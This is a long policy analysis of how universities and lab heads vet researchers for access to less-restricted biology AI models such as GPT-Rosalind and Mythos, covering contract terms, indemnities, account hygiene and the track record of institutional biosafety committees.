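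A university could also involve its institutional biosafety committee (IBC) by requiring the committee's approval for AI access. The mainline terms cover only research that the institution has authorized, and the applicant must have obtained all required internal approvals. An applicant who skipped the committee would therefore be making a false declaration to OpenAI. Without that requirement, a university could get access without its committee knowing.

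This is probably a smaller loss than it sounds, because a biosafety committee doesn't judge whether people are trustworthy. The controls OpenAI does ask for are better aimed at deliberate misuse.

### What the university promises

Those controls appear in the contract for the mainline models as warranties, which are promises that a statement is true and may give the other party a legal claim if it is false. OpenAI asks the customer to check which of its statements apply. They include misconduct policies with channels for reporting problems, such as an anonymous hotline, and baseline insider-risk controls, which guard against people who already have legitimate access. OpenAI's examples of these controls are periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties for people with special privileges, and background checks "where appropriate".

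The last is a named lead who monitors insider threats and oversees access to the programme. This gives OpenAI a single contact at a university where the relevant knowledge is spread across several offices. But the lead won't know that a student has started asking the model about a different virus unless the PI reports it. The lead also needs enough standing in the university to question a professor's choice of users.

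OpenAI takes much of this on trust. The terms allow it to demand more documents or assurances, but don't require it to inspect the hotline or read the access reviews. The university also decides when a background check is appropriate, so a university that checks every doctoral student who gets access and one that checks none could both sign the same warranty in good faith.

The duty to report problems is stricter. The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorized access, any misuse or compromise of its access, or any violation of the terms. Suppose the PI learns on a Friday evening that the student has lent her login to her collaborator. The university would have until Saturday evening to tell OpenAI, and possibly less, because the clause is unclear about whether the 24 hours start when the violation happens or when somebody discovers it. The PI would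 have to know about the deadline and how to reach the lead on a weekend. A university that waited for a formal misconduct inquiry would almost certainly miss the deadline.

The university must also tell OpenAI about material changes to the information on its application. Failing to report outdated information is a material breach, which can justify ending a contract. If the named lead left and nobody replaced her, the university would have to report it. Whether it would have to report one student's departure would depend on what the application said about users.

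OpenAI can then take any action it thinks necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand further assurances, add conditions or go to court. The terms give the customer no hearing, appeal or deadline for a decision. Feldman and colleagues wanted a person to review accumulated warning signs before a suspension, but OpenAI does not promise this in its terms. The power to act immediately is easy to defend when a company is worried about an engineered pathogen, but a university with 500 users would still want to know how to regain access.

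This power could also discourage universities from meeting their duty to report violations within 24 hours. The contract doesn't protect a university that reports promptly, so after an honest report about one student, everyone there could lose access. Hiding the violation would also breach the contract, but OpenAI could act on that breach only if it found out. Universities would be more willing to report if OpenAI promised that, after a prompt report, it would normally act against the individual first.

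OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version on the application page, and a customer accepts the new terms by continuing to use the programme. Changes are not retroactive. A university's lawyers may negotiate the agreement only once, so someone at the university needs to keep checking the page.

### An indemnity that some public universities may not give

The mainline terms also require the customer to indemnify OpenAI if someone uses the approved credentials in violation of the terms and OpenAI has to pay a third party as a result. The customer must then cover liabilities, damages and costs, including reasonable legal fees. Suppose another member of the student's lab uses her account to design a toxin, people are hurt, and they sue OpenAI. If OpenAI settles for $50 million and spends $5 million on lawyers, the university could owe it $55 million.

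The clause covers "any use" of the credentials that violates the terms. It might apply even if someone stole a well-protected login, because it doesn't require the university to have been careless. It also overrides any conflicting term in the main agreement, which could include a limit on the customer's liability.

However, the clause applies only to violations. If the student followed the rules and her design later contributed to an accident, the clause wouldn't make the university reimburse OpenAI. Even after a violation, the university would have to pay under the clause only if someone connected the harm to the credentials and OpenAI ended up owing money. Investigators might never trace a pathogen back to a conversation with an AI model.

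Even with the indemnity, OpenAI remains responsible to the people who were hurt, who didn't sign the contract and could still sue it. The clause only lets OpenAI seek its money back from the university, and it can recover no more than the university can pay. Similarly, a bank that relies on another firm's customer check remains responsible.

OpenAI makes an exception for a customer that is a "government entity prohibited by law from agreeing to this Section". This matters for American state universities because state constitutions and statutes often restrict a public body's power to take on open-ended debts or give up the state's protection from lawsuits. Many public universities refuse or rewrite indemnity clauses for that reason. The restrictions vary by state, so the signing official has to check the law that applies to that university.

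The indemnity clause does not apply if the university counts as a government entity and state law forbids the indemnity outright. OpenAI would then have to cover the $55 million in the example itself or find another legal basis for recovering it. It might sue for breach of contract if the university had given a false warranty, but state immunity or limits on damages could block or reduce recovery. The injured people might sue the university directly, subject to the state's limits. The warranties, the 24-hour notice and the threat of suspension would remain.

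If state law allows a university to agree only to a limited indemnity, perhaps one that covers only its own employees' negligence or is capped at a fixed sum, it might still prohibit this one, which has no such limits. OpenAI and the university would probably have to negotiate a narrower clause. Adding "to the extent permitted by law" would let them agree on the wording but leave both unsure how much the university would have to pay.

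Under the exception, a private university and a state university in the same city could get the same models after the same checks, but only the private one would have to reimburse OpenAI. The terms don't require stricter vetting or insurance from the state university instead, although OpenAI could add such conditions. Whether Rosalind customers give a similar indemnity depends on their contracts. According to OpenAI's help page, they must accept "the applicable terms", but the page doesn't reproduce those terms.

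### What careful vetting is worth to the sponsor

Even a private university that accepts the full indemnity may have little financial reason to vet its users carefully. Suppose it has 500 users and spends $200 a year reviewing each one, for a total of $100,000 a year. The $200 might pay for a short interview with the PI and a check of the student's project and whether she still needs access.

Suppose these reviews reduce the yearly chance of a serious violation by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.3% to 0.2%. The university's expected yearly saving is then 0.001 times the cost of a serious violation, which exceeds $100,000 only if a violation would cost the university more than $100 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a sponsor has only a weak incentive to prevent a rare disaster, even an enormous one.

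A university deciding on financial grounds alone would count only the losses it expected to bear itself. If the violation would do $10 billion of damage to the public, the reviews would prevent an average of $10 million of damage a year, a hundred times what they cost. But a university that expected to bear only $20 million of that damage would save an average of $20,000 a year, a fifth of what the reviews cost, so it would skip them.

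The indemnity narrows this gap only when it is likely to be enforced. If one serious violation in four led to a successful claim against the university, the reviews would pay for themselves only if the loss in those cases exceeded $400 million. Few universities could easily pay that much, and increasing a claim beyond what a university can pay doesn't affect its decision. A state university that can't give the indemnity may have almost none of this incentive.

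Loss of access is a more believable penalty because OpenAI can impose it without going to court, but it is much smaller. If access is worth $2,000 a year to each of the 500 users, losing it for a year costs them $1 million in total. Reducing the chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points saves an average of $1,000, far less than the reviews cost.

The threat of suspension works better against common violations, such as shared logins and accounts left open after people leave. If the same reviews reduced the yearly chance of suspension for these violations by 10 percentage points, they would save an average of $100,000 a year, which would just cover their cost. The threat can therefore give a university a good reason to keep its user list accurate. It gives much less reason to look for the rare student who plans to cause harm, unless checking the list happens to identify that student too.

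Reputational damage could add far more than either. A university whose approved user helped cause an outbreak might lose donors, applicants and research partners, and its leaders might lose their jobs. A state university would face this too, whatever state law said about indemnities. A large research university could plausibly lose $100 million this way after a notorious attack, though nobody can estimate the figure with much confidence.

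However, the public would have to learn which university had vouched for the attacker. OpenAI requires customers to report violations to it, but its terms don't provide for publishing them or for a registry shared with other developers. Smaller failures may stay private, so a university with poor vetting could keep a good reputation for years. Concern for its reputation can also make a university slower to report a suspicion, which works against the 24-hour rule.

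Whoever pays for careful vetting may not be the one harmed if it isn't done. A research office would have to find the $100,000 in its budget, while a suspension would interrupt the biologists' work and the president would be blamed for a scandal. The principal investigator, who knows the student best, might lose access along with everyone else but wouldn't owe OpenAI anything under the university's indemnity.

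A university could justify the expense more easily by reviewing fewer people more closely. If 50 of the 500 users do work sensitive enough to need the least restricted models, reviewing only them at $200 each would cost $10,000. If that still reduced the chance of a serious violation by 0.1 percentage points, the reviews would pay for themselves if a violation would cost the university itself more than $10 million. OpenAI's tiers give a university a rough way to find those 50, since a biologist who only needs help with literature and data analysis may not need Research access.

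## Research groups where the lead scientist adds the members

A laboratory of 20 people can rely on its principal investigator (PI) to keep track of users, while a university with 500 users needs an office to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic both run plans in which the company checks one scientist, who then adds students, postdocs and sometimes outside collaborators. Of the three main plans, only OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan gives groups a model with fewer restrictions on biology. Anthropic's Claude Team plan for scientists and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers offer the ordinary models free or at a low price, with the usual restrictions on biology.

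Students generally can't apply for these plans themselves. A doctoral student who designs altered viral proteins, for example, would need her supervisor to apply and then add her.

| | Rosalind Academic Plan | Claude Team plan for scientists | ChatGPT for Academic Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less-restricted biology | Yes, once OpenAI approves the lab | No | No |
| Who applies | A PI or designated lab lead at a US university | A PI or equivalent at a university or nonprofit research institute | A research faculty member or postdoc |
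| Seats | Up to 30 | 1 to 25 | 3 |
| Who can join | Members of the lab | Members of the lab | Two collaborators from the same or another academic institution |
| Length of the offer | Up to 12 months | 12 months, then it renews at the current price | Up to 12 months |

### The plan that unlocks biology

OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced the Academic Plan on 15 October 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026) that an accepted lab gets up to 30 seats on ChatGPT Business, a subscription for teams. Those seats also include OpenAI's ordinary commercial models. According to OpenAI's help page, joining a workspace doesn't automatically give anyone GPT-Rosalind, so a lead scientist should be able to give a summer student access to ordinary ChatGPT only.

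The plan is for labs at universities without an Enterprise agreement, so if two virologists do the same work at different universities, one may manage the list of users herself while the other needs the university's help. The difference comes from a software contract, not from how risky their work is or how well they supervise their students.

According to OpenAI's help page, the PI or lab lead applies, manages the members and controls their access to the model. Members who can't find GPT-Rosalind are supposed to ask the PI. The page doesn't describe any duty to interview a student, record why she needs the model or tell the university when she leaves. It mentions verification requirements specific to the plan, but doesn't describe an identity check on each member. If the plan works like the Rosalind preview, in which OpenAI checked the applicant's ID, the company would confirm the PI's identity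 and rely on the PI for up to 29 other people.

The help page also doesn't specify whether labs on the plan get the Discovery tier or the Research tier. The newest model, listed there as GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to a limited set of organizations with Research approval, so a PI shouldn't assume the plan includes it. Discovery would be the more sensible default because OpenAI monitors it more strictly, and a lab run by one busy professor is less able to monitor its own users than a company with compliance staff.

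Under a plan like this, the PI takes over most of the sponsoring institution's job. The university hired the PI and admitted the students, but its signing official and biosafety officer may never see the list of users. Its institutional biosafety committee (IBC) probably won't either, unless a university rule requires it. A university that wants to know which labs use less-restricted models will have to ask them.

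Cutting off one lab is easier than cutting off a whole university because it would interrupt the work of perhaps 20 people. The lead scientist who chose the members would also lose access, and so has a personal reason to be careful, which an administrator in a central office may not have. However, members who did nothing wrong would still lose access.

### Ordinary models and lighter checks

Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) lets a verified principal investigator (PI) add members of the lab, including postdocs, graduate students and other researchers. Each lab can have one plan. Applicants confirm their affiliation and briefly describe their research on the sign-up page, which has the same title. Anthropic reviews most applications within five to seven business days, and the PI can add people as soon as the approval arrives.

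Anthropic confirmed when it launched the plan that a seat doesn't change which biology questions the models will answer. A premium seat costs $15 a month and provides five times as much usage as a free one. Anthropic also offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits per project. Either would let the doctoral student ask more questions, but Fable would still send her virology questions to the weaker model.

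Anthropic's rules about members are mostly meant to prevent abuse of the discount. If a PI adds ineligible people to get more cheap seats, Anthropic can end the promotional price immediately and may suspend or terminate the account. Under the promotional terms, the PI doesn't have to judge whether members are honest or what they want the model for, although Anthropic's general terms still apply. Leaving out that check is reasonable for a product that the public can buy anyway. If a PI wrongly adds someone, Anthropic loses a standard seat that normally sells for $20 a month.

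These light checks would be a poor basis for giving out Mythos. The University of Rhode Island told its researchers that the plan covers up to 25 lab members, "including postdocs, students, colleagues, and collaborators". Anthropic's terms mention only members of the lab. A PI who relied on the university's notice might add a student's collaborator at another university and break the terms without realizing it. With an ordinary model, this is a billing problem, but with a less-restricted one, the loosely worded notice would give access to people the developer never meant to include.

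OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires the lead in the round opening on 23 November 2026 to be a research faculty member or postdoc who has published in a relevant field in the past three years. The lead gets three seats on ChatGPT Plus, a paid subscription that the public can also buy. One seat is for the lead and the other two are for collaborators, who can work at the same academic institution or a different one.

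The terms were different when the programme began in July. A lead could invite up to four people, all from the lead's own institution, and each had to confirm their affiliation, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The University of Oklahoma (2026) told applicants to verify their affiliation through SheerID, an outside verification service. Under OpenAI's current instructions, the lead invites each collaborator at an institutional email address, and the collaborator signs in with that address. OpenAI doesn't mention a separate affiliation check for collaborators there. Earlier awards keep their old terms, so two labs in the same department may follow different rules.

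An institutional email address shows that a university gave someone an account, but not that the university knows about the collaboration or agreed to sponsor anyone. If OpenAI relied on these addresses when lead scientists add group members for access to Rosalind, a lead scientist could vouch for someone employed by another university, which might learn of it only after something went wrong.

The lead may also be temporary. Postdocs often have short contracts, and if one took a new job halfway through the year, two collaborators would be left on a plan that nobody at the original university was responsible for. OpenAI also has a route in which the institution manages the seats, which would avoid this problem but return most of the work to the central offices.

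The current version is designed to reach many people quickly. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI promised 50,000 new grants on a first-come, first-served basis, which could cover 150,000 people at three seats each. For the first round, it had planned a lottery after receiving more than 13,000 applications. A lottery is a fair way to share free subscriptions among eligible scientists, but it would be a poor way to choose who gets fewer restrictions on virology.

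### Anthropic's separate route to Mythos

A biologist who needs Mythos has to go through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program instead of the Team plan. Its interest form, *Claude Mythos access*, covers cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic will contact people who sign up if their organization may be eligible. The form doesn't say how Anthropic chooses organizations, but the wording suggests that a scientist's employer matters, even though Anthropic also invites life scientists to apply.

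Neither the form nor the announcement of the Team plan explains who vets the individual scientist. Anthropic's partnership with the US government doesn't settle this, because officials might check every applicant or might only advise Anthropic on which organizations to admit.

How the student gets access depends on who vets the users. If Anthropic approves her university and lets it choose them, the programme is a form of delegated vetting, and her supervisor might be able to add her. If Anthropic or the government checks each person, she would have to pass that check herself, and her supervisor's opinion would be only one piece of evidence. A university should find out which arrangement applies before promising Mythos to its labs.

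Individual checks could also divide a research group. Suppose a lab has 20 seats on the Team plan and two of its members pass the checks for Mythos. The other 18 would have to send their virology questions to Opus or ask one of the two for help. Occasional requests like this are normal in a laboratory, but if they become routine, the two approved scientists are effectively deciding who else can use the model.

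### How people get access without an individual check

Someone can use a less-restricted model without anyone having checked them individually. This can happen in four ways, all possible in a well-meaning lab.

| How the person comes to be covered | Main safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The PI adds a seat for a new member | An individual identity check before the seat becomes active | The check doesn't reveal what the member wants the model for |
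| The PI adds a collaborator from elsewhere | An identity check and approval from the collaborator's own institution | Neither institution supervises the shared work closely |
| A member leaves but keeps the account | An expiry date and regular comparison with personnel and student records | The account stays open until the next check |
| Several people use one login or shared tool | Named seats and a ban on sharing | Nobody reports the sharing |

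An identity check is useful even for a student whom the PI sees every day. The developer may have removed her from another group's plan two years ago without the PI knowing, and it can only connect her to that removal if it knows who she is. The check also lets the developer confirm that one person hasn't joined under several names. It can't show whether the student has a good reason to use the model, so somebody still has to ask her about that.

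A PI can vouch less reliably for an outside collaborator than for members of her own lab. She may know the collaborator's papers well without knowing whether he is still employed, who else works in his lab or whether his university has disciplined him. His own institution is more likely to know, so it should approve his access separately, as happens with controlled genomic data. This would take longer than sending an invitation, and he might be unable to join if his university had no agreement with the developer. The PI could reasonably complain about the delay, but letting her add him herself would make her responsible for someone she can't supervise.

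Shared logins also make the developer's records unreliable. When each person has a named seat, the developer can trace a worrying request to whoever made it. If three students share an account, the developer may suspend the wrong one, and the PI may question her about a request she didn't make.

OpenAI bans sharing Rosalind credentials, and its Academic Plan doesn't include access to the OpenAI API, which lets other software send questions to a model. This makes it harder for a lab to build its own Rosalind tool and let everyone in the building use it. Organizations with separate API approval can build internal tools, but each tool would need its own sign-in if the organization wanted to know who had asked what.

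A ban on sharing seats works best if people can get their own quickly. A lab that has filled all 25 seats on Anthropic's plan, or one whose new postdoc has to wait weeks for approval, has a reason to share. Developers could reduce the temptation by offering temporary seats for short visits. They could also let a PI replace a departing member immediately, as long as the new person passed the same checks.

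### Accounts that people keep after leaving

Laboratories lose members all the time as students graduate and postdocs find new jobs. Suppose a group has 20 seats and 30% of its members leave each year, which is six people. If the PI takes 90 days to remove each of them, the average number of outdated accounts is the number of departures per year multiplied by the delay in years:

6 × 90/365 ≈ 1.5

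Across 1,000 similar groups, about 1,500 of the 20,000 accounts, or roughly 7%, would belong to people who had left. These figures are invented, but the method works for any group if departures are spread fairly evenly over the year. Most of these people would be harmless, and many would be doing similar research elsewhere. But the PI would no longer supervise them, and the university's assurance that they belonged there would be out of date.

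An outdated account matters more for Rosalind than for an ordinary model, because it gives the holder access that they couldn't simply buy. Keeping a free seat on an ordinary model saves them the price of a subscription.

The number of outdated accounts is proportional to how long PIs take to remove people who leave. If PIs removed them within a week, the 1,000 groups would have about 115 outdated accounts at any time instead of 1,500. A PI might not manage this, because removing an account is easy to forget during a busy month and the person who left has little reason to send a reminder.

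Regularly comparing each lab's list of accounts with personnel records would catch some of the accounts that PIs forget to remove. If the university did this every 90 days and removed everyone who had left, people would keep their accounts for an average of 45 days after leaving, and the 1,000 groups would have about 740 outdated accounts at any given time. With a check every 30 days, they would have about 250. A computer could do most of the comparison, but the university would need each lab's list, which it may not have if the PI runs the plan.

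Personnel records don't cover everyone. Many students appear only in the registrar's records, and an outside collaborator may appear in neither. Even accurate records can miss a change of project. If a student moves from a vaccine lab to a cancer lab at the same university, she is still enrolled and her login still works, but she no longer has a vaccine project. The lead scientist of the vaccine lab has to notice and remove her from the group. A monthly email asking lead scientists to confirm each member would catch this case if they read it.

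An expiry date limits how long former members keep access if nobody remembers to remove them. In ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, all the seats in a group end on the same date, so a collaborator who joins in the tenth month gets only two months of access. But a yearly expiry date is a weak safeguard on its own. If nobody removed the six people who left the group of 20 during the year, outdated accounts would rise from zero to six, an average of three. The 1,000 groups would have about 3,000 on average, twice as many as if each person were removed after 90 days.

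Anthropic's Team plan doesn't have the same cut-off. After 12 free months, it renews automatically at the current price unless the lab cancels. A bill for seats that had been free might prompt a PI to look at the list of members.

Anthropic also has a rule about inactive accounts, but it wouldn't help much here. If nobody in a group uses the plan for 90 days, Anthropic may end the discount and deactivate the group's account. One active student would be enough to prevent that, even if six other seats belonged to people who had left. A separate inactivity limit for each seat would close abandoned accounts, but it wouldn't affect the more important case, a former member who still used their seat every day.

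Single sign-on, which lets people use their university login for other services, could close accounts sooner. Anthropic includes it in the Team plan. If the lab connects the plan to the university's login system and the university disables a student's login when she leaves, she can no longer use it to sign in to Claude. The PI would probably need the IT department's help to set this up. Single sign-on would be less useful at a university that lets graduates keep their logins.

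The number of seats also affects how many outdated accounts a group can keep. A group of 20 with 25 seats could leave five outdated accounts open and still have room for every current member. With only three seats, the lead would have to remove somebody before adding a replacement. Developers could limit outdated accounts by giving each lab only slightly more seats than it needs, though too tight a limit would encourage members to share accounts.

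### Who notices when a member's use looks suspicious

An accurate list won't show what current members are doing. In 2026, Anthropic itself detected suspicious biology work by several researchers and blocked their accounts without knowing whether they meant harm, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which drew on New York Times reporting. A lead scientist might not have reported the work, since sensitive virology is routine in some labs.

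Developers and PIs would often need each other's information to make sense of a warning. The developer might see that a student has started asking about a different virus, while the PI might know that the lab won a grant to study it last month. Messaging the PI could prevent an unnecessary suspension, but it would be a mistake if the PI were involved in the misuse or had a strong reason to protect the project.

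A plan for access to less-restricted biology AI should include a second contact at the university, outside the lab. The named lead in OpenAI's contract for whole organizations could do this job. This contact would need a current list of the group's users and the authority to question the lead scientist about them, but wouldn't need to approve every new student. Requiring that approval would remove most of the convenience of letting the lead scientist add members.

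## The record of institutional biosafety committees

Nearly every American research university already has an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which sits outside the lab and can stop a professor's experiment. A university that needs someone to question a lead scientist about AI users might turn to its IBC first. How well that would work depends partly on how well IBCs have done their existing job, and the evidence on that is patchy. The studies most critical of IBCs date from 2002 to 2010. Later surveys mostly counted staff rather than checking whether committees read what they approve.

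### What happened when an activist asked for the minutes

In 2004, Edward Hammond, founder of the Sunshine Project, a bioweapons watchdog group, faxed 390 committees asking for their meeting minutes. NIH already required committees to keep minutes and give them to anyone who asked. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that many universities declined and that some didn't seem to have an active committee. Hammond said that Utah State University, then a hub of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

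The Sunshine Project published its findings as *Mandate for Failure*. According to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, fewer than 5% of 439 committees, or at most 21, provided what the group considered an "adequate" level of public oversight. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a reposted news article, reports that Hammond evaluated 218 college and university committees. The 439 also included institutes and companies, which may explain much of the difference.

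The survey mainly measured whether committees answered a letter from an outsider, so a committee that reviewed every experiment carefully but didn't reply would have scored badly. The worst results are still alarming, because a committee that has no minutes may not be reviewing anything. The Sunshine Project also campaigned against weapons research, so it wasn't a neutral judge of what counted as adequate.

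The government was then asking the committees to look for research that someone could misuse as a weapon, and Hammond argued that broadening their mandate in this way would be "unsound, and potentially dangerous". The committees and the NIH office investigating his complaints replied that many universities had simply misunderstood broadly written guidelines. The office sent two memoranda to clarify what it expected.

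In a second survey, the Sunshine Project (2006) gave committees about six weeks to reply and warned that it would file a formal complaint with NIH against any that didn't.

In October 2021, 17 years after Hammond's first survey, Undark repeated the exercise on a small scale. It asked eight institutions in the New York City area, among the best-funded research institutions in the country, for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks and several reminders, none had sent any minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and an invitation, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months.

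The committees did better in their meetings than in their correspondence. Undark's reporter watched three meetings and described brisk discussions of a wide range of research. At New York Medical College, members debated which containment level a study of adeno-associated viruses needed. At Columbia, a community member with clinical research experience questioned whether a lab had done enough to keep the SARS and MERS coronaviruses from mixing. Three meetings held in front of a journalist are a weak sample, but they show that a committee that is slow to release its minutes can still ask sensible questions.

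### Reviews that bypassed the committee

The early record also includes failures in the reviews themselves. A group of researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of the committees that responded weren't training their members, and that many approved research through expedited reviews without input from the full committee. Both practices broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that the relevant experiments reached the committee.

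The institutions reported these failings themselves, so the findings are hard to dismiss as an activist's reading of the evidence. The true numbers may well have been worse, since a university that had neglected its committee had little reason to fill in the questionnaire.

Other criticism from the same years is weaker evidence than it seems. Stanford CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the notice for a February 2008 talk, promised an analysis of survey data from hundreds of institutions over four or five years and said the findings showed serious ongoing problems. Hammond and Margaret Race of the SETI Institute published an evaluation in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* that year, but it isn't an independent check on Hammond's own surveys.

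Zach Adelman, a young insect geneticist, joined Virginia Tech's biosafety committee in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH decided that the committee wasn't functioning properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman told Undark that lead scientists had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping".

He later became the chair. He and the biosafety staff assessed research protocols of 50 to 100 pages each and assigned them to members who knew the subject. If nobody at the university did, he asked someone at another institution. The committee considered the researcher's experience, laboratory and training, and tried to judge whether the work would be safe for the staff and the community.

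Adelman sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough while he was seeking tenure, which requires the approval of senior colleagues. AI vetting would put a junior committee member in the same position, with less to support an objection. A chair who rejects a containment plan can point to a rule about airflow or waste, but one who doubts whether a professor's student is honest would have to tell the professor so.

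Defenders of the system accept that not every committee was good. Adelman came to believe that committees work if they have a dedicated chair and strong university support. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programmes are rare in her experience, because a university with one risks trouble. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a long-standing critic, has served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years and says it functions well. He blames failures elsewhere on a built-in conflict of interest, because the institution that does the research also judges it.

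The surveys of 2002 to 2010 found untrained members and experiments that never reached the committee. These are failures at reviewing containment, the job committees were built to do. The defenders' best point is that much of the early criticism was not about containment. Refusing to send out minutes is a failure of transparency, but it doesn't show that anyone approved a dangerous experiment.

### What NIH does when a committee fails

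NIH can cut off funds or require advance approval of every project, but only after someone notices a failure. NIH's *rDNA Compliance Reminder*, an older notice to institutions, announced site visits for the coming year. But in 2022 Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of the responsible NIH office, told Undark that the agency did not audit committees "because that isn't really our role as a funder". Instead, it worked with institutions on problems as they arose.

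Problems therefore came to light mainly when someone reported them, so one man sending faxes could have such an effect. A university that reviewed almost nothing could go for years without hearing from NIH if nobody complained and nothing went wrong in the lab.

Neither NIH's biosafety policy page nor its latest draft policy gives a count of how often the agency has actually withheld money, which matters a great deal here. Undark wrote that NIH can pull funding "at least in theory", but the penalty it described at Virginia Tech was a large amount of extra work for the committee. That deters the people who have to do the work, but it is much less severe than the loss of a university's research funds.

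For AI access, this weakens two of the signs of a trustworthy institution that Feldman and colleagues suggest: having an IBC and already being under federal oversight. Federal oversight of IBCs consists largely of NIH waiting for reports. A developer that wanted to know whether a university's committee worked would have to check for itself.

Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, have gone further than NIH. Both cities require anyone who does recombinant DNA research to have a biosafety committee, whether or not they take NIH money. Both also have independent city committees that can review research. In Boston, a committee convened by the city's public health commission must approve all work at the two highest containment levels, and the commission also inspects labs.

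It isn't clear how much safety this adds. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the local rules don't necessarily make research safer and that delays can frustrate scientists. An official at the commission said its inspections provide assurance that federal oversight alone cannot. Neither offered figures. The arrangement does include an outside body that can check the institution's judgement, which delegated vetting lacks.

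### A full office, one person, or nobody

The committee's members are mostly volunteers with other jobs, so they depend heavily on support staff. The *IBC overview* from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee lists the duties of its professional office. The staff review applications before the committee does, audit labs for biosafety and biosecurity, keep data on the biological materials in use, train people and maintain the training records. They also coordinate with the committees that review animal and human-subjects research. An office like this could plausibly manage a list of AI users.

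Many institutions have few or no biosafety staff. In March and April 2024, Gillum, Tran and colleagues invited 1,096 biosafety professionals and committee contacts to take a survey, and they analysed replies from 520 people in the United States (*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, 2024). Of the 392 who gave the number of biosafety or biosecurity practitioners at their institution, 19 reported none and 68 reported one, together 22%, while 137 (35%) reported five or more.

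The real share of institutions with little or no staff is probably higher than the survey's figure. The survey counted people rather than institutions, so an office of ten could send ten replies and a one-person office only one. An institution with nobody in the role was also less likely to be on the mailing list.

In the same survey, 295 respondents described how they divide their time between biosafety and biosecurity. Of these, 205 spent about three quarters or more of that time on biosafety, and only 17 spent most of it on biosecurity. Most biosafety officers have some security duties, so the idea of a malicious insider wouldn't be new to them, but watching for one is a small part of the job.

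Gillum and colleagues also found that respondents at institutions with larger teams reported more effective ways for staff to raise concerns about rule-breaking, such as anonymous hotlines. This is weak evidence because respondents were rating their own employers, but the finding is plausible. It is relevant because OpenAI asks organizations in its contract whether they have such channels. A university with a large biosafety office could probably confirm this with more confidence than a college where the biosafety officer also runs chemical safety.

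Staffing seems to have improved. *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals* (Tran, 2025) compared surveys from 2013 to 2024, the last of which appears to be the one above. The share of respondents working alone fell from 30% to 18%, while the share in teams of five or more rose from 21% to 37%. Half of respondents had a doctorate by 2024, up from 27% in 2013.

But the share of respondents who spent a quarter or less of their time on biosafety rose from about 25% in 2013 to 39% in 2023. Teams may have grown partly by adding people who do biosafety alongside another job, though the mix of respondents also changed between surveys. The surveys are the best available support for the claim that practice has improved since the early scandals. They show more people with better qualifications, but not whether those people catch more bad protocols.

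Even a university with biosafety staff may give its committee little dedicated support. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey (Johnson and Dobos, *Applied Biosafety*, 2019), found that 57% of institutions had at least one full-time post supporting the IBC, compared with 86% for the animal research committee and 85% for the board that reviews human-subjects research. At most institutions surveyed, the biosafety officer and the committee reported to different parts of the administration, so a university would have to decide which of the two would be in charge of AI access.

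As a hypothetical example, suppose a small college's biosafety officer works one day a week, or about 400 hours a year. If 50 researchers wanted access to a less-restricted model and each needed a two-hour check, the checks would take 100 hours, a quarter of the officer's time. The officer also has to inspect labs, train staff and prepare everything else the committee reviews, so the college would probably either approve everyone quickly or approve hardly anyone.

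### Committees for hire

An institution without its own committee can pay a company to run one. The customers are mostly biotechnology companies and clinics that run trials of gene therapies or other treatments made with recombinant DNA. Undark reported that by early 2022, three companies maintained more than 1,000 committees between them.

Each client gets a committee that meets NIH's membership rules, but the same people fill many of the seats. Advarra, one of the companies, contracts with a core group of experts who serve on hundreds of committees. It also keeps a network of residents in every major US city who can join at short notice to represent the local community. It aims to review a proposal within six business days.

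The client pays for the committee. Chris Jenkins, the founder of a competitor, Clinical Biosafety Services, told Undark in November 2021 that companies paid around $6,000 a year and that the members he recruited earned about $150 per meeting. His company had 37 full-time employees and more than 500 committees, or nearly 14 per employee. At those rates, paying five members for eight meetings would use up a client's annual fee, so the business depends on most clients needing few meetings or paying extra for them.

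A company that often said no might lose customers. Advarra's head of biosafety services, Daniel Eisenman, replied that nobody's pay depends on the decision and that rubber-stamping would ruin the company's reputation. His answer is fair, and university committees also have a conflict of interest, since most of their members work for the institution whose research they review. David Gillum, first author of the 2024 survey, questioned whether these committees truly represent the institution and the community, but still thought they met NIH's requirements.

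A reviewer's distance from the lab probably matters little for judging containment. An expert in another state can read a protocol and tell whether the proposed containment level suits the virus, perhaps better than a generalist on site. Distance matters far more for vetting people, because the main argument for letting an institution vouch for its researchers is that someone there knows them, and a reviewer who sits on hundreds of committees will usually have met none of them.

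Because institutions can hire commercial committees, having an IBC is also a poor test of an institution. If a developer required one, a small protein-design company or a front company with a convincing lab could meet the requirement for about the price of a laptop or two. Developers would learn more by asking who runs the committee and when it last required changes to a project.

### Public minutes and NIH's new draft

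NIH now requires institutions to post the minutes of every IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025 on a public website, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Committee rosters are also public, and they list members' names and roles and contact details for the chair and biosafety officer, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*.

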